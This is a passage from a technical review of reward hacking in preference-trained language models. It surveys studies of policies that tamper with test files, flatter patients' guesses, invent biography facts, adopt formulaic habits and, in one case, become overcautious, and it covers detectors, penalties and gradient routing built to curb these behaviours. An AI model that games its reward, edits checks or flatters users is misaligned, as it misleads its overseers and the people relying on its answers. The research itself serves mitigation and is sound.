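Each model was edited to remove the three or four kinds of hack on which it did worst. On new pairs of those kinds, the models then preferred the good response 86% of the time on average, up from 62%. Fine-tuning on the same examples, mixed with ordinary preference data, raised this to only about 70%.

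The edits had side effects. On kinds of hack that Liu and colleagues hadn't targeted, three of the eight models got worse, by up to 1.9 points. On RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, average accuracy rose for seven of the eight, but one model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 36% to 29% and another's in code fell from 44% to 37%. A direction that separates hacked legal answers from good ones evidently also carries some information about correct mathematics and code. The RM-Bench averages are slightly inflated, because the strength of each edit was chosen partly using RM-Bench scores.

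Liu and colleagues tested only the reward models and trained no policy against them. This leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because training pushes a policy toward whatever the edited reward model still overrates. *ODIN* also passed its tests on fixed pairs, but its policy still collapsed when Fu and colleagues trained it for longer.

### Do written rubrics escape the problem?

A rubric avoids some of these errors by design. Its score has an upper limit, like PAR's, and a response can't earn credit for the same criterion twice, so padding gains nothing once every criterion is met. A rubric also doesn't reward length or a confident tone unless its writers include them as criteria.

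But a judge model still has to assess whether a response meets each criterion, and a policy can learn to produce responses that the judge wrongly accepts. Giving the judge the correct answer doesn't prevent this, as the stray brackets in Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiments showed.

Omissions are harder to fix. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives one point each for naming side effects, asking about allergies and suggesting a follow-up visit. An answer that does all three and recommends a dangerous dose gets full marks, because nobody thought to include the dose in the rubric. Training would favour such answers over a safe one that didn't suggest a follow-up visit. More judges wouldn't help, since they would all apply the same incomplete list. A longer rubric leaves fewer gaps, but someone has to notice a gap by reading the policy's responses before they can write a criterion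 to close it.

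## What happens when a judge penalises hacking behaviours as they appear?

A language model can read the policy's responses and write new criteria during training. Baldo and colleagues used this idea in a method called Dynalize, which produced the counselling and short-story results mentioned earlier. The reward model stays unchanged and remains the main source of reward. A second model looks for faults that seem to raise the reward model's score and writes a penalty for each.

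### How Dynalize works

1. Every five training steps, a large model called the proposer (GLM 5.2) reads 32 responses from the previous batch, two for each of 16 prompts. It also sees their reward model scores and whether each response scored above or below the average for its prompt.
2. The proposer looks for faults in the high-scoring responses, because training already discourages the others. It describes each fault so that a judge can check for it in a single response. A new penalty needs evidence from at least two prompts and must not repeat an existing one, and each round adds at most one.
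3. The penalty joins a buffer of active penalties. It leaves the buffer once none of the sampled responses trigger it.
4. A smaller model, the judge (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B), checks every response against all the active penalties in one pass.

The reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ at step $t$ is then

$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

where $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the buffer, and $h_j$ is 1 if the judge finds behaviour $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Baldo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, losing half a point lowers a response's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50% to 38%. Four penalties lower it to 12%.

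Training compares each response with the average of 16 responses to the same prompt, so a deduction that applies to all 16 cancels out. A penalty can therefore reduce a habit only while the policy sometimes avoids it. This is a good reason to check for new habits often.

The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, trained for 200 steps with 512 responses per step. The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' judgements, and the story reward model on readers' preferences. The proposer runs in the background and doesn't slow training, but the judge adds computation for every response.

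### Results on both tasks

MindEval, the counselling benchmark, rates simulated ten-turn conversations from 1 to 6 on five criteria. EQ-Bench Creative Writing scores stories from 0 to 100.

| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Proxy reward, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
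| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

On both tasks, the penalised policy earned less proxy reward but did better on the benchmark, as expected if the penalties mostly remove reward gained by hacking.

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations, so the counselling scores might partly reflect its own biases. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same conversations. The late advantage was 0.46 points with Kimi-K3 and 0.64 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, compared with 0.45 with GLM 5.2. The advantage doesn't depend on one judge, though no humans rated the conversations.

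### How much early stopping would recover

Part of Dynalize's advantage comes from avoiding the decline late in training, which a developer could also avoid by stopping sooner. The unpenalised counselling run peaked at 3.69, and stopping there recovers 0.30 of the later 0.45-point gap, or about two thirds. That share is 57% with Kimi-K3 as the judge and 78% with DeepSeek. For stories, stopping at the peak of 58.9 recovers about 60% of the gap.

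Early stopping can't recover the remaining 0.15 points in counselling and 1.9 points in creative writing. These gains are modest, and with one run per condition it's hard to know how much of them is chance. But the comparison favours early stopping, because it picks the best checkpoint on the same benchmark used to score it. As with PAR, the penalties are more useful to a developer who can't track quality during training.

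### What spread without penalties

Training on the reward model alone produced the habits described earlier of opening counselling replies with "Okay" and putting "galactic" in stories. With Dynalize, "Okay" spread just as quickly until a penalty that explicitly covered it entered the buffer.

Habits also spread to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In creative writing, the share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. The policy uses the same parameters to write its reasoning and then its answer, so a habit rewarded in the answer can carry over to the reasoning.

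The proposer wrote 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. The counselling penalties cover faults such as asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words at length and offering a list of options. The story penalties cover faults such as raising the stakes to a cosmic scale and adding sentimental epilogues. By the end of training, over 90% of the unpenalised policy's counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 faults, and its replies averaged more than four each, compared with fewer than two for Dynalize.

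That comparison favours Dynalize because the same judge applied the same criteria during training. The proposer's instructions also helped it by naming length inflation, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical exploits. Finding "galactic" unprompted would be a harder test.

MindEval's separate criteria give a better idea of what improved:

| Criterion | Reward model alone, late | Reward model alone, best checkpoint | Dynalize, late |
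|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.54 | 3.66 | 3.73 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 3.98 | 4.13 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.37 | 3.60 | 3.72 |
| Therapeutic relationship | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.79 |
| Natural, unformulaic communication | 2.52 | 3.29 | 3.66 |

The last criterion accounts for about half of Dynalize's overall gain over either the late unpenalised policy or the best unpenalised checkpoint. Compared with early stopping, Dynalize mainly made the replies sound less like a template, but it barely changed the therapeutic relationship score.

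The penalties could also have discouraged explanations that some patients want. Five of the 20 concern explaining too much, such as why a technique works or how sleep affects mood, even though a separate check was meant to remove duplicates. If three of them were active at once, a single explanation could lower the score by 1.5 points. The scores show no sign of harm, since clinical accuracy rose slightly, but MindEval's patients are simulated.

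### Why retraining the reward model did not help

Showing the reward model more of the conversation might help, because its scores could then reflect repetition. Baldo and colleagues therefore trained a policy on conversations with a simulated patient, in which the reward model scored up to four replies and could see the earlier ones. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and several of the same faults appeared, including stacked questions.

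They also retrained the reward model directly on the exploits, but the next policy's exploits were mostly new. To build the extra training pairs, they took unpenalised responses that scored in the reward model's top quarter and matched each with a penalised response to the same prompt. The reward model's accuracy on its test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%.

The new pairs came from earlier policies' responses, so they could teach the reward model only about faults that had already appeared. One of the new penalties was for curt replies such as "Night." These replies may be an overcorrection, since many of the original penalties were for wordiness. Retraining the reward model again might fix that, but it would also mean restarting the policy's training. Dynalize can add a penalty partway through a run, and it again beat the reward model alone when both used the retrained reward model.

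### Exploits that Dynalize would miss

The judge can penalise a behaviour only after it appears, and the behaviour has to be fairly common for the proposer to find it. The method requires an exploit to appear under two different prompts in a sample of 32 responses. Assuming that the proposer recognises every exploit it sees and that the exploit occurs independently across responses, one that appears in 5% of responses has a 47% chance of meeting this requirement in a given sample. At 1%, the chance is 4%. An exploit that appears in 0.1% of responses has only about a 2% chance of meeting the requirement at any point in the 40 rounds of a 200-step run.

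This suits verbal habits, which do little damage until they are common. It is a poor safeguard against rare but dangerous advice.

Baldo and colleagues also trained each policy on a single task. Training on many tasks at once could make exploits harder to find, because an exploit confined to one task would appear in a smaller share of the sample.

### Penalties with an exact detector

If developers already know the exploit, they can build a detector for it before training, and in the best case the detector makes no mistakes. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where this is possible. The model has to use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target value, and it receives one file for its answer and another containing the test. It can pass by solving the problem or by tampering with either file. Comparing the files before and after the model's attempt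 catches every case of tampering.

They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on demonstrations from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain hacks. After RL, the model hacked in 96% of its responses. They then repeated the training with a penalty $p$ for hacking:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Solves the problem and passes the test | 1 |
| Passes the test by hacking | $1-p$ |
| Fails the test | 0 |

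If hacking always passes the test, an honest attempt earns more reward on average only when its chance of success exceeds $1-p$. That threshold is 75% when $p = 0.25$ and 25% when $p = 0.75$. Khalifa and colleagues tried penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and found that larger ones suppressed hacking better.

All the penalties brought hacking below 20%, and the share of problems that the model really solved recovered and kept improving. Prompts that forbade tampering cut hacking faster but also reduced real solutions much more. The stricter prompt brought them to zero, and the milder one left them at around 40%. The penalties also reduced hacking on tasks outside the training environment. As the penalty rose, hacking fell from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems.

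Khalifa and colleagues got their best result without a penalty, by removing the hacked demonstrations before fine-tuning. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout RL, and the model solved about 78% of problems, more than under any other condition. This approach is worth trying wherever developers can check the demonstrations, although most of the exploits in this report arose from the reward model instead.

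### How accurate a detector has to be

Comparing files can't detect flattery, so detectors for open-ended tasks make mistakes. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied the consequences of those mistakes. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in three settings, with ten runs per condition.

One setting involved programming problems, where the model could earn full reward by overriding the tests. In some runs, Wong and colleagues simulated an imperfect detector by flipping correct labels at random. Suppose that such a detector is right with probability $a$, that the penalty equals the reward for a correct answer, and that honest attempts succeed with probability $s$. As shares of that reward, the average earnings are

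$$\text{hacking: } 1 - a \qquad\qquad \text{honest attempt: } s - (1-a)$$

The model gets more reward for honesty than for hacking when $a > 1 - s/2$, where $a$ is the detector's accuracy and $s$ is the share of problems the model solves. If the model solves 35% of problems, the detector has to be right about 83% of the time. That threshold falls to 65% if the model solves 70%.

This helps explain why easier problems reduced hacking. On the standard problem set, where the model initially solved about 20%, every unmonitored run ended up hacking. On an easier set, where it solved about 49%, only 60% of runs did. A developer can therefore reduce hacking without improving the detector, provided the easier problems are still worth training on.

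The formula assumes that the detector's errors are random. Real detectors suppressed hacking less well than simulated ones of similar or lower accuracy. Training against an imperfect detector can leave hacks that it does not flag.

### Penalising sycophancy

Another setting is closer to preference training. The model answered patients' questions, each of which ended with a diagnosis suggested by the patient. Half of these diagnoses were right. An answer earned 1 point if it matched a physician's and 0.5 if it wrongly agreed with the patient, to imitate a reward model with a bias towards flattery.

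A policy that always agreed with the patient would average 0.75 points. A policy that ignored the suggestions would average only about its accuracy, which started at 25% on the standard questions and 56% on an easier set. Agreeing would therefore score higher on both sets, but by much less on the easier one.

Wong and colleagues compared two kinds of detector, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a judge model that read the response. The judge's instructions described reward hacking in general but not this exploit. A simple penalty based on the probe did not reduce sycophancy, while one based on the judge reduced it somewhat.

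They then made both detectors flag responses more readily and switched to the easier questions. They also used a more capable judge, and for the probe they dropped flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. With the improved probe, sycophancy was 22.4 percentage points lower than in unmonitored training, and accuracy on questions without a suggested diagnosis was 1.2 points lower. With the improved judge, sycophancy was 23.2 points lower and accuracy did not fall. Both reduced sycophancy to the level seen when the reward had no flattery bias.

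The probe did this despite being a poor classifier. On test responses, the more sensitive setting caught 75% of sycophantic answers, up from 18%, but it also flagged 48% of the others. These false alarms probably reduced accuracy so little because dropping a good answer only wastes it, whereas penalising it would teach the model to avoid good answers. Easier questions also explain part of the result, since the unmonitored runs used the harder ones.

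### Penalising invented facts

In the third setting, the model wrote short biographies. The reward added up scores for detail (the number of factual claims), correctness (the share of claims that Wikipedia supported) and writing quality. Doubling the weight on detail was enough to make the model invent facts.

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
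| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Double weight on detail, no detector | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Same, with simple judge penalty | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Same, with improved judge penalty | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Same, with improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

Wong and colleagues counted a biography as hacked if it scored above 0.70 for detail and below 0.20 for correctness. The improved judge penalty eliminated hacking, a drop of 86.2 points, while the improved probe cut it by only about 9. With the judge, quality recovered fully, but correctness recovered only partly, to 0.32, compared with 0.49 for a model trained on equal weights.

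Whether the penalty reduced performance depends on the measure. The model trained with the improved judge wrote biographies that were almost three times as accurate as the hacking model's, and better written. But it scored lower, 1.25 against 1.46, on the measure Wong and colleagues used, which was the equally weighted sum of the three scores with a deduction for overly simple sentences. Every claim the hacking model invented added to its score on this measure.

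An earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), covered the programming and sycophancy settings. Its best methods performed about as well as training without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. The later study concludes more cautiously that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance, though the judge in the sycophancy setting came close.

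### Confining hacks to parameters that developers can remove

A detector can also decide which parameters learn from a response, without changing the reward. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, introduced a method of this kind called GRAFT. It freezes the original model and adds two small sets of new parameters, one to keep and one to discard. Both are active while the model generates responses to the training prompts. Leaving aside some details, the two sets receive the updates

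$$g_{\text{keep}} = \sum_{\text{unflagged}} \nabla \ell \qquad\qquad g_{\text{discard}} = \sum_{\text{unflagged}} \nabla \ell + 2\sum_{\text{flagged}} \nabla \ell$$

where $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient from one response. Flagged responses change only the parameters that developers will discard. Their gradient counts double because they update one set of parameters instead of two. Without the doubling, being flagged would weaken a response's influence, which would act as a mild penalty. The model also trains on a separate task that it can't hack, using only the parameters to keep, so that they work well by themselves. After training, the developer deletes the other set.

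Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Countdown-Code with Qwen3-8B and a detector that could recognise only one of three kinds of hack. GRAFT raised the share of problems the model solved in a version of the task that didn't allow hacking from 60.2% to 79.2%, though elsewhere the paper puts the average gain at roughly 16 points. The hacking rate fell from 4.7% to 1.6%. With a reward penalty using the same detector, the hacking rate was about 26%. When the team kept GRAFT's structure but ignored the detector, so that every response updated both sets, the model solved about as many problems but hacked 22% of the time.

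In six small tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, GRAFT reduced hacking more than the reward penalty did, but often led to worse performance on the intended task. Ward and colleagues suggest two reasons. Useful skills can end up in the parameters that developers delete. And because the reward still favours hacking, the model may produce so many hacks during training that it has few good responses to learn from. GRAFT can also fail to remove hacks that differ from those flagged during training. In an addition task, when the researchers swapped which hacks the detector could recognise, the final model hacked about 60% of the time.

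GRAFT's advantage also depends on which method it is compared with. Inoculation prompting worked as well as GRAFT when only half of the Countdown-Code prompts allowed hacking. This technique instructs the model to hack during training and removes the instruction afterwards, so that the model associates hacking with the instruction.

The team also adapted the method to supervised fine-tuning, training Qwen3-32B on coding-agent recordings, half of which contained hacks. With only a fifth of the hacks labelled, the GRAFT model never hacked on 99 test tasks, even when instructed to. A model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked about 30% of the time under the same instruction and solved about as many tasks. Without the instruction, most methods had similarly low hacking rates. Each result came from a single training run.

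### Which use of a detector suits preference training

Neither GRAFT nor the Countdown-Code penalties have been tested with a reward model trained on human preferences, where exploits are more varied and much more common. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling task, over 90% of the unpenalised policy's replies late in training showed at least one of the 20 faults. If training dropped every such reply, or let it update only parameters that are later discarded, the final model would learn from fewer than one reply in ten. Deductions can still distinguish a reply with one fault from a reply with five, so they seem better suited to habits that almost every response shares. Dropping or rerouting responses makes more sense for exploits that are serious, clearly defined and still uncommon.

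## Which parts of quality suffer: fluency, helpfulness or variety?

A judge's penalty made the invented biographies more accurate and better written, but it lowered Wong and colleagues' overall performance score. Such conflicts arise because "quality" covers several properties, and one can improve while another gets worse. Fluency is whether the text reads as well-formed language. Helpfulness is whether it does what the user needs. Variety is how much responses differ from one another. Retained abilities are skills the model had before preference training, such as translation, which the reward may never measure.

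### What unrestrained training does to fluency

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using a range of KL coefficients. Labelers compared the results with summaries written by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

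One heavily optimised policy lost both fluency and variety. It summarised a man's wish to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". All eight published samples from this policy contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting" and a plea spelled "pls", even though the posts cover subjects as different as a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, so a check on content alone might have missed the problem.

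Preventing reward hacking did not reduce fluency. Labelers rated the better-controlled policies above models trained only on demonstrations for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy got a perfect overall rating for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model.

However, broken text doesn't always come from hacking. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained to write code for graphics processors that began to produce nonsensical, repetitive output, which the paper attributes to unstable training. Adding a KL penalty made the reward plateau, while clipping large gradients worked. A developer who assumed the model was hacking might have accepted slower learning unnecessarily.

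### Why perplexity flatters a KL penalty

Researchers often measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable. For a response of $T$ tokens, perplexity under the reference model is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

This measure is biased towards policies that stay near the reference model. An identity that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses for another purpose shows why. Rearranged, it is

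$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = H(\pi) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. The left side is the logarithm of perplexity before dividing by length. A KL penalty directly reduces the last term, so it lowers perplexity unless entropy rises by as much. The text need not be any more fluent. A policy can also lower its perplexity by losing variety, which reduces the entropy term.

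In the earlier example with three possible responses, if each is treated as a single token, the reference model's own responses have a perplexity of 2.1. A policy that always gives the vague answer scores 1.7, one that always gives the useful answer scores 2.6, and one that always produces the exploit scores 100. Perplexity can therefore be used to detect the exploit policy, but it ranks the vague policy above the useful one.

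Stiennon and colleagues found that a supervised model's probabilities stopped predicting labelers' preferences after RL. When two summaries came from a smaller supervised model, labelers preferred the one that a 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model rated more probable 62% of the time. When both came from the RL policy, they did so only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while the reward model still agreed with labelers on 62% of pairs. Length probably explains some of the failure, because each extra token lowers a summary's total probability and labelers tended to prefer the longer summary. Perplexity corrects for length but still gives better scores to predictable text.

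Very predictable text can also be bad. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that quality falls when likelihood is very high or very low. A policy that keeps repeating one sentence can have low perplexity, because language models assign high probability to continued repetition. Counts of repeated phrases and stray symbols, along with human ratings of coherence, are safer measures than perplexity. Computing perplexity with an unrelated model would remove the KL penalty's direct advantage, but bland text would still score well.

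### When restraint makes answers less helpful

Human ratings give the clearest evidence that a regulariser can be too strong. Ouyang and colleagues varied the KL coefficient while training InstructGPT and had labelers rate the answers. Ratings peaked at a coefficient of around 0.01 to 0.02 and were poor both with no penalty and at 2. The low ratings with no penalty are consistent with reward hacking, and those at 2 with undertraining, since such a strong penalty leaves the policy little room to learn what people prefer.

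Newer experiments that vary the penalty mostly measure something other than fluency, helpfulness or variety. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied it on summaries and on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and scored the results with a reward model. The score did not rise steadily with divergence, which the paper attributes partly to noise between training runs. A developer who tried each setting only once could easily mistake this noise for an effect of the penalty.

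In mathematics, where accuracy can stand in for helpfulness, the effect of a KL penalty varies widely. *PrAg-PO* (2026) raised the KL coefficient in GRPO to 0.04, which delayed the collapse of training but substantially lowered accuracy. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), GRPO without a KL penalty raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 41.5% to 54.0%, and including the penalty made relatively little difference. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) suggests that staying close to the starting model preserves useful behaviour if that model is capable but hinders learning if it is weak, which may partly explain why results differ. Mathematical tasks also have fairly reliable rewards, so a penalty has less hacking to prevent and any loss of accuracy is easier to see.

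A strong penalty can also keep answers short if the reference model writes short ones. At 6.7 billion parameters, differences in length explained about a third of the advantage that Stiennon and colleagues' policy had over the supervised model, so holding length fixed would have lost that third. Some of it may have come from padding, but the policy improved most in coverage, and covering more of a post takes more words. A length-controlled win rate removes the gains from padding along with those from the extra coverage that longer answers allow.

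Excessive caution is harder to attribute to constraints on optimisation. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this caution came from the labels, because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts. If so, the policy generalised this preference too broadly, and a stronger KL penalty might have made it less cautious.

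Truthfulness scores can hide a loss of helpfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO gave truthful answers 59% of the time, and 57% of its answers were both truthful and informative. When researchers instructed the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, the truthful share rose to 93%, but the share that was both truthful and informative fell to 19%.

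Restraints aimed at particular faults need not have these costs. Dynalize, for example, improved all five counselling scores.

### What RLHF does to variety

A model can lack variety by giving similar answers to a repeated prompt, or by answering different prompts in the same style. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) measured both, comparing three ways of using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model: supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model.

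For the diversity tests, they used models trained to summarise Reddit posts. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and applied three measures:

- the number of distinct word sequences, corrected for length
- the average difference in meaning between summaries, using sentence embeddings
- how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied each other

The RLHF policy's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the supervised model's by the first two measures, but the third showed no meaningful difference. Across summaries of different posts, the RLHF policy was still less varied by most measures, but the gap was much smaller.

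Best-of-16 used the same reward model without reducing variety across posts, so the reward model alone can't explain the loss. But best-of-16 stays much closer to the supervised model than RL usually does, with a KL divergence of at most about 1.8 nats, so the comparison can't show whether PPO would have reduced variety at the same divergence.

The RLHF policy's answers became less varied, but it generalised better than the supervised model. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF policy's answers on both summarisation and instruction following, including on inputs unlike the training data. The advantage was clearest on instructions with several steps.

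The result for news summaries is less certain. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 and human labelers compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary 24% of the time and the supervised summary 8% of the time, while the labelers preferred each 30% of the time. This tiny sample gives no evidence that people shared GPT-4's preference for RLHF.

In initial tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in variety. They suspect that their measures, which suit short texts, worked poorly on longer answers.

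### Why a stronger KL penalty did not restore variety

Kirk and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty coefficient reduced both performance and the variety among summaries of the same post. They had expected a stronger penalty to increase variety but reduce performance, since it pulls the policy towards the more varied supervised model.

This can't hold for every coefficient if training reaches the optimum, because an infinite penalty would return the supervised model. But the penalty does allow a policy to drop answers before training reaches that point. In the three-response example, a policy that always gives the vague answer has a KL divergence of only 0.51 nats, even though it never gives the useful one. If we swap the two models in the formula, the divergence is infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both divergences in RL for reasoning. Raising the penalty sharply reduced the ordinary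 KL divergence, but the swapped version fell much more slowly, so the policy was still missing some of the reference model's solutions.

Other work predicts the opposite. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a policy can't represent the ideal solution, as is usual for a real network, a weak penalty pushes training towards a few high-scoring answers. *Benefits and Pitfalls* likewise found that a KL penalty preserved variety in planning tasks, with some loss of training accuracy. Kirk and colleagues' result shows that raising the coefficient isn't a dependable remedy, but that result comes from one model and one task.

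### Where sameness comes from

Part of the cause may lie in people's judgements. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as the true reward plus $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and a noise term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives

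$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the reference model is twice as likely to produce the first. With a bias of $\alpha = 0.1$ and a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 2 and the trained policy produces the first joke four times as often as the second. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.02 raises the exponent to 6 and the ratio to 64 to 1. A small bias can therefore remove most of the variety among equally good answers, and a weak KL penalty increases the loss.

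Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of responses that annotators had rated equally correct. Annotators tended to rate the more predictable response as more helpful. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 when predictability was measured with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates use the average log probability per token, so a developer can't put them straight into the formula, which uses the log probability of the whole response. Some of the measured bias could also be a reasonable preference for clear writing, since the more predictable of two equally correct responses may be clearer.

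Even an unbiased reward could make outputs less varied. Expected reward is highest when the policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, so training favors dropping the alternatives even if they score only slightly lower. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument and adds that the KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that the policy learns to choose outcomes in proportion to their reward.

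Training data also affect how much variety a model loses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two versions of the open Olmo 3 models after each stage of training. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RL in the same order, but they lost different amounts of variety depending on their data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites researchers who traced one open model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Removing such stories might help more than changing the penalty.

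Some reports of sameness are probably exaggerated. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) show that a prominent study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which will always resemble each other less. A smaller effect remained under a stricter baseline. Kirk and colleagues avoid this problem because they compare different models on the same prompts. Fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised models can also be more varied than their target data.

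Prompting may recover much of the lost variety without retraining. Zhang and colleagues prompt a model to write several responses and state a probability for each. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from ordinary prompting. The stated probabilities may contribute little, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers at once worked about as well or better. With both methods, the model could still produce answers that it rarely gave by default. A developer who can prompt for variety may prefer that to weakening a restraint on hacking.

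### Abilities that the reward never tests

Ouyang and colleagues measured what preference training did to GPT-3's existing skills. They also tried adding ordinary pretraining text during RL, so that the policy kept practising next-word prediction. This added a third term to the usual objective:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

where $z$ is a passage of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the added term. The table shows results for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests common sense. "With examples" means that the prompt included solved examples of the task.

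| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, without examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

Adding pretraining text recovered most of the losses on tasks with examples in the prompt, and labelers liked the answers about as much as they did without it. It did little for DROP without examples, where supervised fine-tuning had already caused most of the loss. It also roughly doubled training time.

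Raising the KL coefficient worked much worse than mixing in pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues tested both on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. When they raised the KL coefficient to 2, 100 times the default, accuracy on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. A weight of at least 20 on the pretraining loss restored accuracy on both datasets with only a small loss of reward.

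A likely reason is that the KL penalty compares the models only on responses to the RL prompts. If few prompts involve translation, the penalty does little to preserve that ability. Pretraining text trains the policy directly on a much wider range of language.

Preference training can still erode other skills. One of Duan and colleagues' policies lost accuracy on HellaSwag even though its reward model was designed to resist hacking. *ARMOR* concludes that the KL penalty is not enough to keep RL both stable and improving, and proposes adding anchor samples that the current policy didn't generate. That proposal resembles the InstructGPT remedy, although *ARMOR* is about reasoning. Neither result shows how large the losses are in today's leading models.

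### Separating the harm of hacking from the cost of preventing it

Varying the strength of a restraint helps to show whether reward hacking or the restraint itself caused a loss of quality. A loss caused by hacking should grow as the restraint weakens and should depend on which reward model the developer uses, while a loss caused by the restraint should grow as it gets stronger.

By this test, reward hacking caused the garbled summaries, and the measures against it caused the poor human ratings at a KL coefficient of 2. Forgetting is a more plausible cause of the benchmark losses, since training on pretraining text reversed much of them. Neither hacking nor its prevention explains these losses well, because some began before RL and a KL penalty 100 times stronger didn't remove the rest. Optimizing the reward can still destroy particular skills, as it did when Wang and colleagues' policy learned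 to leave factual questions unanswered.

The evidence doesn't yet show whether the loss of variety comes from the reward model's errors or from optimisation itself. Typicality bias should reduce variety more under a weak KL penalty, but Kirk and colleagues found less variety under a strong one. The two results come from different models and measures, and neither separates the two causes. It is also unclear whether the loss of variety counts as hacking. If people really prefer the familiar joke in every comparison, the policy ends up telling everyone the same joke even though the reward model judges every pair correctly.

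## How should hacking rates be compared at matched quality?

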